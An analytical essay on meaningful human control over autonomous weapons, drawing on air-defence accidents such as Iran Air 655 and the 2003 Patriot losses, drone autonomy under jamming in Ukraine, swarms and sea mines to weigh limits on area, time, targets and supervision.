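Narrowing a weapon's target profile reduces the number of wrong objects that fit it, but also makes the weapon miss real targets, such as a tank under branches or at an odd angle to the sensor. A cruder profile detects more tanks, but also more objects that aren't tanks. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that reacts to the heat of any vehicle engine. A commander who uses it believing she is attacking armoured vehicles could do great harm on a road that civilians also use. She therefore has to know everything that fits the profile, including the things she doesn't want to hit.

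Even a perfect target profile can't reflect that a bus has stopped carrying troops. Programmers can add a no-strike list of schools and hospitals, as Boulanin and colleagues suggest, but the list protects only places somebody has mapped, which excludes a clinic that moved into a warehouse last week.

### Area, time and number of attacks

Limits on area and time keep the commander's information relevant. If she has studied one valley and knows that its villagers have left, a weapon confined to that valley for an hour will probably meet what she expects.

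CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes how the United States applied such limits before anyone debated them in Geneva. In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a mine anchored in deep water that released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. Nobody supervised it after activation, but it stayed in one place, its software ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The essay rates the risk of an unintended attack as extremely low.

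After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon, to find missile launchers that fired and then quickly moved. It could fly 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. The tests succeeded, but the Defense Department never fielded it. The department's leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area or time grew. A data link would have let an operator check each target, but it would have raised the price and created new vulnerabilities.

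CNAS takes this as evidence that the American military restrains itself. It is good evidence of restraint in that case, but the leaders of one department made the decision, and their successors could decide differently about a similar weapon.

Area limits are weakest when the commander knows least about where the target is. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, flew to a ship's estimated position. If it found nothing there, it searched the whole area that the ship could have reached since launch. Doubling the flight time roughly quadruples that area. To be useful against a moving ship, the missile needs a limit loose enough to let it search waters that nobody has checked. Jamming can also defeat an area limit if the weapon relies on satellite signals to stay inside it.

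Time limits reduce the chance that circumstances will change, but some changes take only a minute. Fuel also limits how long a weapon can search, but it can't replace a time limit because it is unrelated to how long the commander's information stays true. LOCAAS, for example, could search a larger area when its targets were closer, because it had more fuel left on arrival.

A cap on the number of engagements limits how many times a weapon can repeat a mistake but, unlike the other limits, doesn't make the first mistake less likely. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small munitions over an area of about 450 by 150 metres, and each can select and attack its own armoured vehicle. So a weapon confined to a small area can still make dozens of attacks, while a single-warhead drone can roam over a whole district and make only one. A cap on each weapon also does little to limit the total number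 of attacks if an army launches five hundred of them. The ICRC's word "scale" covers this better than a count per weapon.

### Clearing civilians away and stopping the weapon

A navy can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft by radio. On land, troops can put up fences and signs. If these measures work, recognition errors do much less harm, because there are few civilians for the weapon to mistake for a target. They work best at sea and in the air, where traffic is sparse and carries radios. Keeping civilians out of the area is much harder in a town, where people may have nowhere else to go.

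Anti-personnel mines are the main cautionary example. Armies relied on fences and signs because nobody could supervise a mine, but civilians kept getting hurt, and in 1997 many states agreed to a ban. A farmer who ignores a sign to reach his cow is still a civilian, and Boulanin and colleagues stress that clearing an area of civilians doesn't relieve users of their legal duties.

The ICRC finds that armed forces use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or kept out. But this may be changing. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's arms and conduct of hostilities unit, said in August 2026 that forces now use such weapons in "broader environments", which increases the risk to civilians.

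A live override is the only one of these measures that lets a person respond to something nobody foresaw. It requires a radio link, enough information about the situation, and time. The delay between an operator's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, and in missile defence the engagement may be over by then. Operators are prone to automation bias, but also to the opposite mistake of dismissing a correct warning after many false alarms.

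Supervision need not be constant. A drone flying to its search area needs less attention than one that has arrived, armed itself and begun looking for targets. But the enemy is most likely to jam the link then. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that users who expect jamming must rely more on other limits, such as a narrow set of targets and a fail-safe. Emily Defina suggests in Grounded Curiosity that designers may need to make autonomous systems work at human speed so that people can intervene. Working at that speed could suit a drone hunting parked vehicles, but not a gun defending against an incoming missile.

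A self-deactivating weapon needs no communications link to shut down, return or destroy itself when its time runs out, when it leaves its area or when it detects a malfunction. This makes the other limits more credible, because a two-hour limit means little if the weapon is still armed in the third hour. But the mechanism can fail, and a weapon that destroys itself over a village may hurt people there. The Geneva draft accepts such a mechanism in place of deactivation by a person, but the mechanism responds only to conditions set in advance, so a timer will not stop the weapon early if the enemy surrenders.

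### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how the limits work together:

Expected wrong attacks = area × hours × lookalikes per square kilometre per hour × chance of misidentification

A lookalike is a civilian object that resembles the target and comes within range of the weapon's sensors. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Use | Area (km²) | Hours | Lookalikes per km² per hour | Chance of misidentification | Expected wrong attacks |
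|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 20 | 2 | 0.05 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Farmland, half the area and time | 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 10% | 0.05 |
| Open sea | 20 | 2 | 0.001 | 10% | 0.004 |

Over farmland, the weapon meets about one lookalike an hour across the whole 20 square kilometres, or two per flight. It misidentifies one in ten, so on average it makes one wrong attack every five flights. Halving both the area and the time cuts the risk to a quarter. Over open sea, the same weapon with the original limits makes one wrong attack in 250 flights.

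To make the farmland flight as safe as the one at sea, the commander would have to search no more than 0.8 square kilometres for an hour. That is probably too little to find anything that moves, so she would need to close the roads or have a person check each target. At sea, she could search 100 square kilometres for 20 hours before the risk reached 0.2, the same as on the original farmland flight. A treaty that limited every weapon to 20 square kilometres and two hours would be too lax over farmland and needlessly strict at sea.

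Tightening one limit can also lead people to loosen another. Suppose a narrower target profile cuts the chance of misidentification to 5 per cent, but the weapon finds real tanks only half as often. If the commander doubles the flying time to make up for it, the expected number of wrong attacks is back at 0.2. The number of flights also matters, because a risk of 0.05 may look tolerable for one flight, but a hundred such flights would produce about five wrong attacks.

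The formula gives an average, which can hide whether errors are spread out or clustered. Software that mistakes one tractor for a rocket launcher will probably make the same mistake with every tractor of that model. An average of 0.2 could mean one wrong attack in every fifth flight, or ten wrong attacks in one flight out of fifty. The cap on engagements is most useful when errors cluster in a single flight. Swarms make such errors harder to predict. The ICRC warns that weapons acting together may behave in ways that none of them would alone.

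The formula also assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the sensor. An enemy can put a decoy tank beside a clinic, or disguise a real tank as a lorry so that engineers loosen the target profile. For such reasons, the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. The density of lookalikes also changes. One family fleeing along a road is usually followed by others, so an average taken last week is little help in estimating the density during the hour when a village empties.

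Even the 10 per cent figure would be hard to establish. If testers showed the weapon thirty lookalikes and it ignored every one, its true error rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. To show that the rate was below 0.1 per cent, testers would need to show it about 3,000 lookalikes without a mistake, and the result would hold only for conditions like those of the test.

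Finally, the formula counts objects rather than people, who are the concern of proportionality. It counts a mistaken strike on an empty van the same as one on a full bus, and it leaves out civilians who die when the weapon correctly hits a tank next to their house. No law sets an acceptable number of wrong attacks, so a low result does not mean that a launch is permitted.

The inputs may be more useful than the answer. The ICRC argues that someone who activates a weapon without knowing which objects other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it is carrying out an indiscriminate attack, which is unlawful. A commander who has no idea what to enter for lookalikes is in roughly that position.

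### Control over a weapon's whole life

The commander depends on people who worked on the weapon years earlier. She can set a time limit only if a designer built in a timer, and she can estimate errors only if testers measured them. In 2018 the Geneva experts divided a weapon's life into phases in which people can build in control: early study, research and development, acquisition, deployment, use, and a review afterwards. Acquisition includes testing and a legal review, and deployment includes training and mission planning.

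Boulanin and colleagues describe how control can be exercised in the early phases, when lawyers can tell engineers which limits the user will need to set. Trials with ordinary operators can show, while there is still time to change the screen, whether a supervisor can follow what the weapon is doing. In August 2026 the ICRC urged states to keep two such duties in the Geneva text: to test these weapons in realistic and varied conditions, and to ensure that the functions which identify, select and engage targets are adequately predictable and reliable. According to Just Security, commanders should oversee software updates after delivery and, if an update changes the system substantially, obtain a new legal review where one is needed.

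Critics object that sharing control among so many people widens the gap in responsibility that Amoroso and Tamburrini feared. If a drone hits a school bus, the designer can point to the army's specification, the tester to the contract, the commander to the tester's error rate, and the operator to a lost radio link. Just Security writes that "no single actor bears all responsibility", which fairly describes how control works but is also what worries the critics. Boulanin and colleagues concede that distributing control may dilute moral responsibility, and add that people may come to blame the machine.

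Stop Killer Robots (2026) says the chain of command must always be human. But the drone that hit the bus had a human chain of command, and everyone in it could blame someone else.

A better reply is that people can share the work without dividing the final duty. Just Security argues that states must specify who makes each judgement, where and when. The designer would answer for the weapon's features, and the tester for reporting the error rate honestly. The commander would answer for using the weapon over that road at that hour, and she couldn't meet that duty by pointing to a test certificate. If the error rate was missing, or came from tests in a desert, she should have refused to launch.

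The reply is convincing if someone was careless, because investigators would know whose work to examine. It is less convincing if everyone did their job competently and the weapon still hit the bus. Someone might still have to explain the decision and change the limits for the next flight, but a court might rightly find nobody guilty of a crime.

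## Air and missile defence

Delegations in Geneva, including Singapore's, cite the automatic defences that warships have carried since about 1980 as a reason not to require human approval of every engagement. Their argument is mainly about time, which can be estimated.

### From detection to interception

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes the sequence that air defence systems follow. A search radar detects an object, and a computer tracks its course and speed from repeated readings. The computer and the crew then decide what the object is and whether it is a threat. They check its path against zones that take account of civilian and friendly flights. Some systems also send a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly jet with a faulty transponder will fail to answer, just as a hostile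 missile would.

If several threats approach at once, the computer ranks them by rules that people programmed. In manual mode, an operator then authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires by itself at anything that fits its parameters, while an operator watches and can abort. The interceptor, either a missile or a burst of shells, then flies out to meet the target.

The time left for a person is whatever these steps don't use up:

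Time for a person = (distance at detection ÷ speed) − tracking time − interceptor's flight time

Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 25 km away, the system needs 10 seconds to track it, and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach it.

| Missile's speed | Time until it arrives | Time left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 300 metres per second | 83 seconds | 58 seconds |
| 900 metres per second | 28 seconds | 3 seconds |

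A trained operator with 58 seconds can read a display, ask a colleague a question and decide, but three seconds is only enough time to press a button, not to check whether to press it. Faster computers help only a little. Bode and Watts report that many close-in systems, the short-range weapons that form a ship's last defence, take about six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode. If tracking took six seconds instead of ten, the operator facing the fast missile would have about seven seconds instead of three.

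A more powerful radar may not help either, because a missile skimming the waves stays below the horizon. A radar 20 metres above the water can't detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is roughly 28 km away. Giving a person 30 seconds to respond to the fast missile would require detecting it at about 50 km, probably from an aircraft or another ship.

The estimate is also generous because it assumes the interceptor can meet the missile just as the missile reaches the ship. If the crew wants time for a second shot after a miss, a person has 43 seconds to approve firing at the slow missile. The fast missile leaves too little time for a second shot even without human approval.

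The argument from time is very strong for fast missiles that appear late, but much weaker for slower targets, including nearly everything that carries passengers.

### Why the automatic mode is widely accepted

Even the campaign for a treaty has mostly not opposed these weapons. Bode and Watts quote a 2020 publication in which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots concluded that the Phalanx and Iron Dome seem to stay within meaningful human control. Its reasons were that they operate within tight parameters in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions rather than people, and allow a human override.

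This acceptance rests on three conditions. The targets have nobody aboard, and few civilian objects fly like an anti-ship missile. The defended area is small, often a single ship or base, so the crew can learn what normally moves around it. The crew is also trained and knows when to switch the automatic mode on and off.

The first condition no longer holds once the system is allowed to fire at aircraft, because an aircraft that fits the target profile may be carrying hundreds of people. The second holds only in part. The ship is still the same size, but a long-range missile system covers airspace that other people use, and the crew can't look out of a window to check what is there. The third may still hold, but training a crew to react quickly to missiles doesn't teach it to recognise an airliner.

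A human can still override the system, but using the override well depends on identifying the target. A former European air defence officer quoted by Bode and Watts said that shooting down a hostile aircraft was easy and that the hard part was identifying it.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared.

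The Aegis system's data were accurate. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis performed as designed, and its tapes showed the aircraft climbing. Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to.

Early in the flight, one operator's console picked up an identification code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The airliner wasn't transmitting that code. The operator had set the console to receive signals from around the airfield, and that area didn't move automatically with the airliner, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room challenged the identification.

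Shortly before the captain fired, another sailor reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, though the sailor's own display would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the report on without checking the read-out in front of him, and the captain kept his own display on the gunboats. Medical experts who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people who expect an attack reject information that doesn't fit. The crew had good reason to expect an attack, since intelligence reports had warned of one that weekend.

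Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, but he effectively had less than one minute to decide, about as long as the operator has against the slow missile in the table.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about the false report of a descent. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive and held Iran mainly responsible. Both defended the captain's decision, given what his crew had told him. But they were judging their own forces, and Bode and Watts point out that the frigate USS Sides received the same radar data and its captain held fire because the aircraft hadn't behaved like a combat aircraft. The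 comparison isn't quite fair, because the gunboats were fighting the Vincennes and another frigate, but it shows that someone could read the data correctly in the time available.

Crowe recommended that the ship's large screens show whether an aircraft is ascending or descending, and that designers separate crucial information from the rest. He also wanted a more formal procedure for designating targets when airliners are nearby. Crist set out to correct a standing instruction under which crews labelled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". This instruction bears on control through limits set in advance, because the people who wrote it had biased the decision before anyone on the Vincennes looked at a screen.

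The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Defense Secretary announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, and that no one was disciplined. His memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense file shows that he had even ordered an administrative censure withdrawn. Bode and Watts report that the Navy then spent seven years on research that led to redesigned displays.

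The inquiry also used the ship's tapes to correct the public account. Crowe had first announced that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the inquiry found it was climbing and inside the corridor. Gubrud and Altmann want states to keep this kind of record, and a fast weapon can keep one as easily as a slow weapon can.

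### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, on 2 April, an American F-18, killing three aircrew in total. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the radar for an enemy one and attacked it.

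Bode and Watts summarise the British inquiry, which found that Patriot had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew sent the IFF signal and got no answer. The track met all the criteria, and they fired. They had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The officer who decided to fire was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training.

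The British inquiry listed several contributing factors, including the classification criteria, the crew's training and firing doctrine, the IFF procedures and the state of the Tornado's own IFF equipment. It also listed the battery's "autonomous" operation, which in air defence can mean working apart from the wider network. The classification criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide rather than on those Iraq was thought to have. This loose target profile could have been narrowed before the war without reducing the time the crew had to decide.

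The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that its operators were trained to trust the software. It acknowledged that defending against heavy missile attacks would require such a design. It was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the poor performance of IFF (identification friend or foe), which had already shown up in many training exercises. According to SpaceNews, the board thought that Patriot had too much autonomy, that operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets, and that the system couldn't combine its own radar data with data from other sensors.

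The board still called Patriot a "substantial success", Fox News reported. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting, according to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*. Counting the two aircraft, it made 11 engagements, 18 per cent of which hit friendly forces. The US Army called this rate unacceptable.

After the losses, Patriot crews had to get specific authorisation from the Air Force before firing. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had long worked on Patriot, wrote that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to wait for approval. The extra approval protected pilots but put the people targeted by missiles at greater risk. Separate rules for aircraft and missiles would be better if the system can tell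 the two apart, but Patriot shot down the Tornado because it misidentified the aircraft as a missile.

The Vincennes crew should have trusted their computer more, and the Patriot crew should have trusted theirs less. A rule that crews always defer to the computer would have made the Patriot error more likely, while a rule that they always rely on their own judgement might have repeated the Vincennes error. Requiring a human decision before each engagement wouldn't have saved the airliner or the Tornado either, because in both cases a person decided to fire. The people deciding needed accurate information in a form they could absorb, and enough knowledge of the system to doubt it for the right reasons.

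### What practice has made normal

Bode and Watts, two scholars of international relations, think these accidents belong to a pattern. They catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 close-in systems, 11 that defend a wider area and six against ballistic missiles. They traced how upgrades to each system had changed the operator's work. Where they found the data, they also recorded the system's reaction time in automatic mode and the number of targets it could handle at once, as rough indicators of how much a person could contribute. They then studied in detail the accidents of 1988 and 2003 and two more airliner losses.

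Bode and Watts found that engineers had automated tasks a few at a time, and that operators had gone from controlling the weapon to monitoring it. Operators who monitor have too little to do for hours and then too much to do in seconds. They also lose track of how the system reaches its conclusions and become prone to automation bias, which experimenters have also measured in other kinds of work. Bode and Watts call the resulting control "meaningless". They would require operators to understand the situation and how the system selects targets, to be able to question its output, and to have a way to abort.

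Their larger claim is about norms, or shared ideas of what is appropriate. States kept buying and upgrading these systems after the accidents and so, the argument goes, came to accept a very small role for the operator without ever debating it. Diplomats in Geneva may write "human control" into a treaty, but the treaty will require little if states interpret the term to mean what armed forces already do. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, repeats the claim and extends it to loitering munitions and decision-support systems.

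There is decent evidence that terms for human control have come to be used more loosely. Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defence system uses lethal fire, but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley wrote that in practice the requirement may mean little more than "a warm body" at the control station. In 2014 a British minister told the House of Lords that a human authorises every release of weapons in UK operations, including by the Phalanx gun. If the gun is in automatic mode, that authorisation can only be the decision to switch it on.

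The evidence that states have accepted a lower standard is weaker. The catalogue uses public sources such as manufacturers' brochures, and Bode and Watts describe its entries as indicative. A reaction time of six seconds is a technical capability, and the rules of engagement, which are mostly secret, determine when a crew may use it. The cases they studied were all accidents, so the study can't show how often operators correctly held fire. The new restrictions on Patriot suggest that the US Army did not quietly accept what had happened, even if Bode and Watts are right that its changes to training were modest.

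Accepting the Phalanx at sea does not commit anyone to accepting automatic fire at aircraft. Bode and Watts warn that governments will cite the Phalanx as a precedent and drop the conditions under which it was accepted. That danger seems real, since the governments' reasons for automation also appeal to armies with quite different weapons.

Two other cases show how much human control depends on conditions outside the control cabin. In 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed 298 people. The launcher was operating alone, so its crew probably had no link to civilian air traffic data. In January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Their commander said the crew had been warned of cruise missiles, couldn't reach their superiors and had about ten seconds to decide.

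Civilian flights were continuing in both places, although more than ten military aircraft had been shot down over eastern Ukraine in the previous four weeks. Closing the airspace would have protected the passengers whether the weapons were in manual or automatic mode. Bode and Watts think manual mode was more likely in the Iranian case, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the automatic settings for cruise missiles would have excluded it. If they are right, human operators shot down an airliner that a narrowly programmed automatic system might not have fired at.

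### Training and design as the remedy

Defenders of these systems answer that holding fire can also kill people. In May 1987, a year before the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had watched the jet for an hour, and the captain decided not to engage it. Afterwards the United States loosened its rules of engagement in the Gulf, which made another such attack less likely but the shooting down of an airliner more likely. No firing threshold can eliminate both risks, though better identification can reduce both.

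CNAS wants better automation and better training. It attributes the Vincennes disaster to commanders overloaded by simultaneous threats, and suggests that software to combine and process the data might have prevented it. It cites a study of operations in Afghanistan, where misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted, and humans made most of those errors. It adds that Patriot and Aegis have automatic modes to handle raids too large for human operators, and that crews can quickly take back control when friendly aircraft are near.

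The remedy fits 1988 fairly well. An arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing would have been easy to add, and somebody might have noticed it. The remedy fits 2003 less well, because taking back control when friendly aircraft are near requires knowing that they are near, and the battery had classified the friendly aircraft as a missile. Hawley and a colleague found that the Army had known about the classification problem and kept promising that a technical fix was coming soon. Meanwhile, the Army's confidence in the automatic mode had led it to cut its crews' training and experience, even though the work left to them had become harder.

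That history suggests that governments should have to show that training and design bring improvement before they rely on it, though it doesn't refute the case for either. Bode and Watts regard stringent training as necessary but warn that it is no panacea. Training is not a complete solution when a missile leaves the crew three seconds to respond, but it can help them decide before the raid whether the automatic mode should be on.

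### Drones by the hundred

Cheap attack drones can also leave an operator short of time, but because of their numbers rather than their speed. A drone flying at 50 metres per second, first detected at 25 km, takes 500 seconds to arrive. After the same deductions for tracking and interception, a person has 475 seconds, nearly eight minutes, to decide, so a single drone gives little reason for automatic fire. But in the war in Ukraine, attackers have sent hundreds of drones in a single night. If 100 arrive together, one operator has less than five seconds for each.

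Adding operators helps with this problem, unlike with the fast missile. Ten operators would have about 47 seconds per drone, whereas ten operators facing the fast missile would still have only three seconds. Radars may detect small, low-flying drones much later, though. If they detected the drones at 5 km, one operator would have 75 seconds for the whole raid, and ten operators would have 7.5 seconds per drone.

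A crew could also approve targets in groups. An officer who sees thirty tracks on the same course from enemy territory, with no civilian flights nearby, can reasonably order the system to destroy all thirty. The crew would then have chosen the targets itself under the Geneva chair's distinction, whereas an order to shoot down any drone that enters the sector tonight would leave the choice to the machine.

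The second order is riskier with drones than with missiles. Some drones fly at about the speed of a light aircraft or a helicopter, and the defenders are probably flying their own drones. Small, slow drones are also hard to hit. Bode and Watts cite media reports of drones destroying Russian-made Pantsir air defence systems in Libya. An army that keeps missing drones will be tempted to broaden the target profile, which would lead to more mistakes. In a 2025 paper, Bode warns that overseeing several networked systems at speed degrades human control even where a person still authorises each attack.

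Some limits that suit a weapon that searches for targets make little sense in air defence. A defender doesn't choose how many drones arrive, so a gun limited to twenty engagements would let the twenty-first drone reach the power station it was protecting. A time limit would work better. The crew could switch on the automatic mode when the raid begins and the airspace is closed, and switch it off before airliners start flying again.

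## Weapons out of contact with their operators

An air defence crew can switch off its system's automatic mode when a raid ends. But a strike drone's crew may lose the ability to stop the drone minutes after launch, and a navy often cannot deactivate a mine once it has laid it. People have to control such drones and mines mainly through the decisions they make before release.

### How jamming changes a drone

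Most small strike drones carry a camera and a radio, so an operator can watch the video and fly the drone into the target. A jammer disrupts the radio link with noise. Armies place jammers near whatever they want to protect, so the link tends to fail just before impact. Suppose a drone flies from its operator towards a jammer 10 km away that transmits with the same power as the operator's radio. In open air, radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the two signals are equally strong when the drone is halfway. With 1 km to go, the jammer's signal is 81 times as strong as the operator's.

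The link can also fail without jamming. The Hornet, a strike drone, communicates through the Starlink satellite network, and a steep dive can turn its antenna away from the satellites and cut the connection, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Business Insider.

Ukrainian developers began working on AI solutions in mid-2023, according to the military news site Trench Art. One result is target lock, in which the pilot marks a target on the video and software then tracks it and corrects the drone's course. If the link fails, the drone continues to the object the pilot marked. The ICRC doesn't count such a weapon as autonomous.

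Other software helps a drone find its way without selecting anything to attack. In *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, Murdoch (2026) reports a Ukrainian defence adviser's warning that Russia's long-range Geran drones can now navigate by stored pictures of the terrain, which makes them harder to divert by jamming satellite signals.

A drone that searches for its own target compares its camera's pictures with stored examples, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*. Another expert told the Ukrainian agency that an operator can guide a drone to the target's area, where it can search for and identify the target even without contact with the operator. He thought an error on a long autonomous flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

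A jammer can turn a human-operated drone into an autonomous weapon in mid-flight. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that a loitering munition may switch between attacks that a person authorises and attacks that AI carries out. One of the crew's most important decisions is therefore what the drone should do if it loses contact before anyone has marked a target. It could fly home, crash in an empty field or start searching for a target itself.

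Autonomy is not the only way to deal with jamming. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag.

### What drones have done in Ukraine

There is good evidence that both sides use target lock. In 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale. By August 2026, many drones had target lock, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment. He added that every system on the battlefield still largely had a human in the loop. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, also finds that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, though she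 thinks it plausible that they will within a few years.

Evidence that drones choose their own targets is much weaker. A deputy commander told the Ukrainian outlet NV that his unit now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it used to make in a week, and gave the Hornet's built-in target detection as one reason. But "detection" could mean that software draws a box around a lorry on the pilot's screen or that the drone attacks the lorry without the pilot's approval, and the number of strikes doesn't show which. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that the Hornet is said to identify targets automatically, but that the AI's precise role is very difficult to know.

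A small difference in wording makes it unclear whether a person chooses the LITAVR drone's target. Ukraine's defence ministry says that the guidance system identifies the target and steers the drone to it, according to UNIAN, which could mean that the drone chooses the target itself. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes the system as identifying the *selected* target, which would mean that a person has already chosen it.

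Ukraine's Spiderweb operation of June 2025 is harder to classify. Trucks secretly carried drones close to Russian air bases, and Ukraine claimed the drones hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine said some drones lost their signal, used AI to follow planned routes, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. People had chosen the bases, but by this account software may have determined which aircraft some of the drones hit. The risk to civilians was probably low, because there are few civilian objects near the bombers on a military airfield.

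Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a more serious but unconfirmed claim. According to a report that surfaced in June 2026, Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. This would conflict with Ukraine's stated position, given in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, that a human must make any decision to strike.

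Claims about Russian drones need the same caution. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, "reportedly" has autonomous targeting. In August 2025 the Snake Island Institute found that Russian systems, like Ukrainian ones, were still mainly operator-driven despite claims of full autonomy. A Russian security source cited by the defence publisher Janes said in September 2026 that most of the Ukrainian drones striking Russia fly autonomously along pre-programmed routes, but a drone that flies itself to fixed coordinates hasn't selected a target.

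Less is publicly known about the use of these weapons outside Ukraine. In May 2025, Pakistan said it had shot down Israeli-made Harop loitering munitions that India had launched. A Harop can home in on radars by itself or attack under an operator's direction, and public accounts don't show which mode India used.

### What a person can approve in a swarm

A swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide the work among themselves. If 50 drones search for vehicles and each finds a possible target every five minutes, a single operator would get a new request every six seconds. More operators would help, but the requests affect one another. If one drone attacks a vehicle, the others change course, so the next operator may be looking at a situation that has already changed.

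In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, predicts that by 2027 people will be partly or fully removed from decisions to engage targets. The article reports that AI drones at the time could not yet hit moving trucks.

A commander can still approve the swarm's task, its area, the kinds of target and the total number of attacks. S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, suggests in her 2023 chapter *Meaningful Human Command* that testers run swarms through many simulated missions at high speed and show people the range of results. The commander would then approve a pattern of behaviour after seeing its failures, or at least those the simulation's designers had thought to include.

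Limits on a whole swarm are difficult to enforce when its members lose contact with each other. If the commander allows ten attacks in total, a drone that can't reach the others can't count their attacks. She could arm only ten drones, or give each group its own share of the ten attacks before launch. An order to stop might also reach only 45 of the 50 drones, so each one also needs its own timer to stop it.

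### Sea mines and torpedoes

Seawater absorbs most radio signals within a few metres. Very low frequencies penetrate further but carry little information. Sound travels much further, but only at about 1,500 metres per second, so a message takes ten seconds to reach a mine 15 km away. Background noise can garble the message, and an enemy can detect it. Some torpedoes trail a wire that lets the crew steer them, but a mine may lie on the seabed for months after the ship that laid it has gone.

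The oldest naval mines exploded when a ship struck them. Modern influence mines can be set off without contact, by a magnetic sensor that detects the steel hull, an acoustic sensor that picks up the engines and propellers, or a pressure sensor that registers the drop in water pressure beneath a moving ship. Designers can narrow the range of ships that set off a mine by requiring several of these readings at once. Even so, a ferry and a troop transport may have similar hulls and engines, and none of these sensors can detect who is on board. CAPTOR, an American mine that released a torpedo, largely avoided this problem because it attacked only submarines, which civilians hardly ever use.

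In 1907, the eighth Hague Convention set rules for weapons out of contact with their operators. An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored one must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target. The convention also requires states to take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping and, if they stop watching the mines, to announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow.

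More than a century ago, states accepted that people would lose control of some weapons and regulated what those weapons could do afterwards. They set a different rule for each device, all based on the idea that a stray weapon should stop being dangerous. But a mine that stays anchored can remain armed much longer, because the convention only requires states to do their utmost to make it harmless after a limited time.

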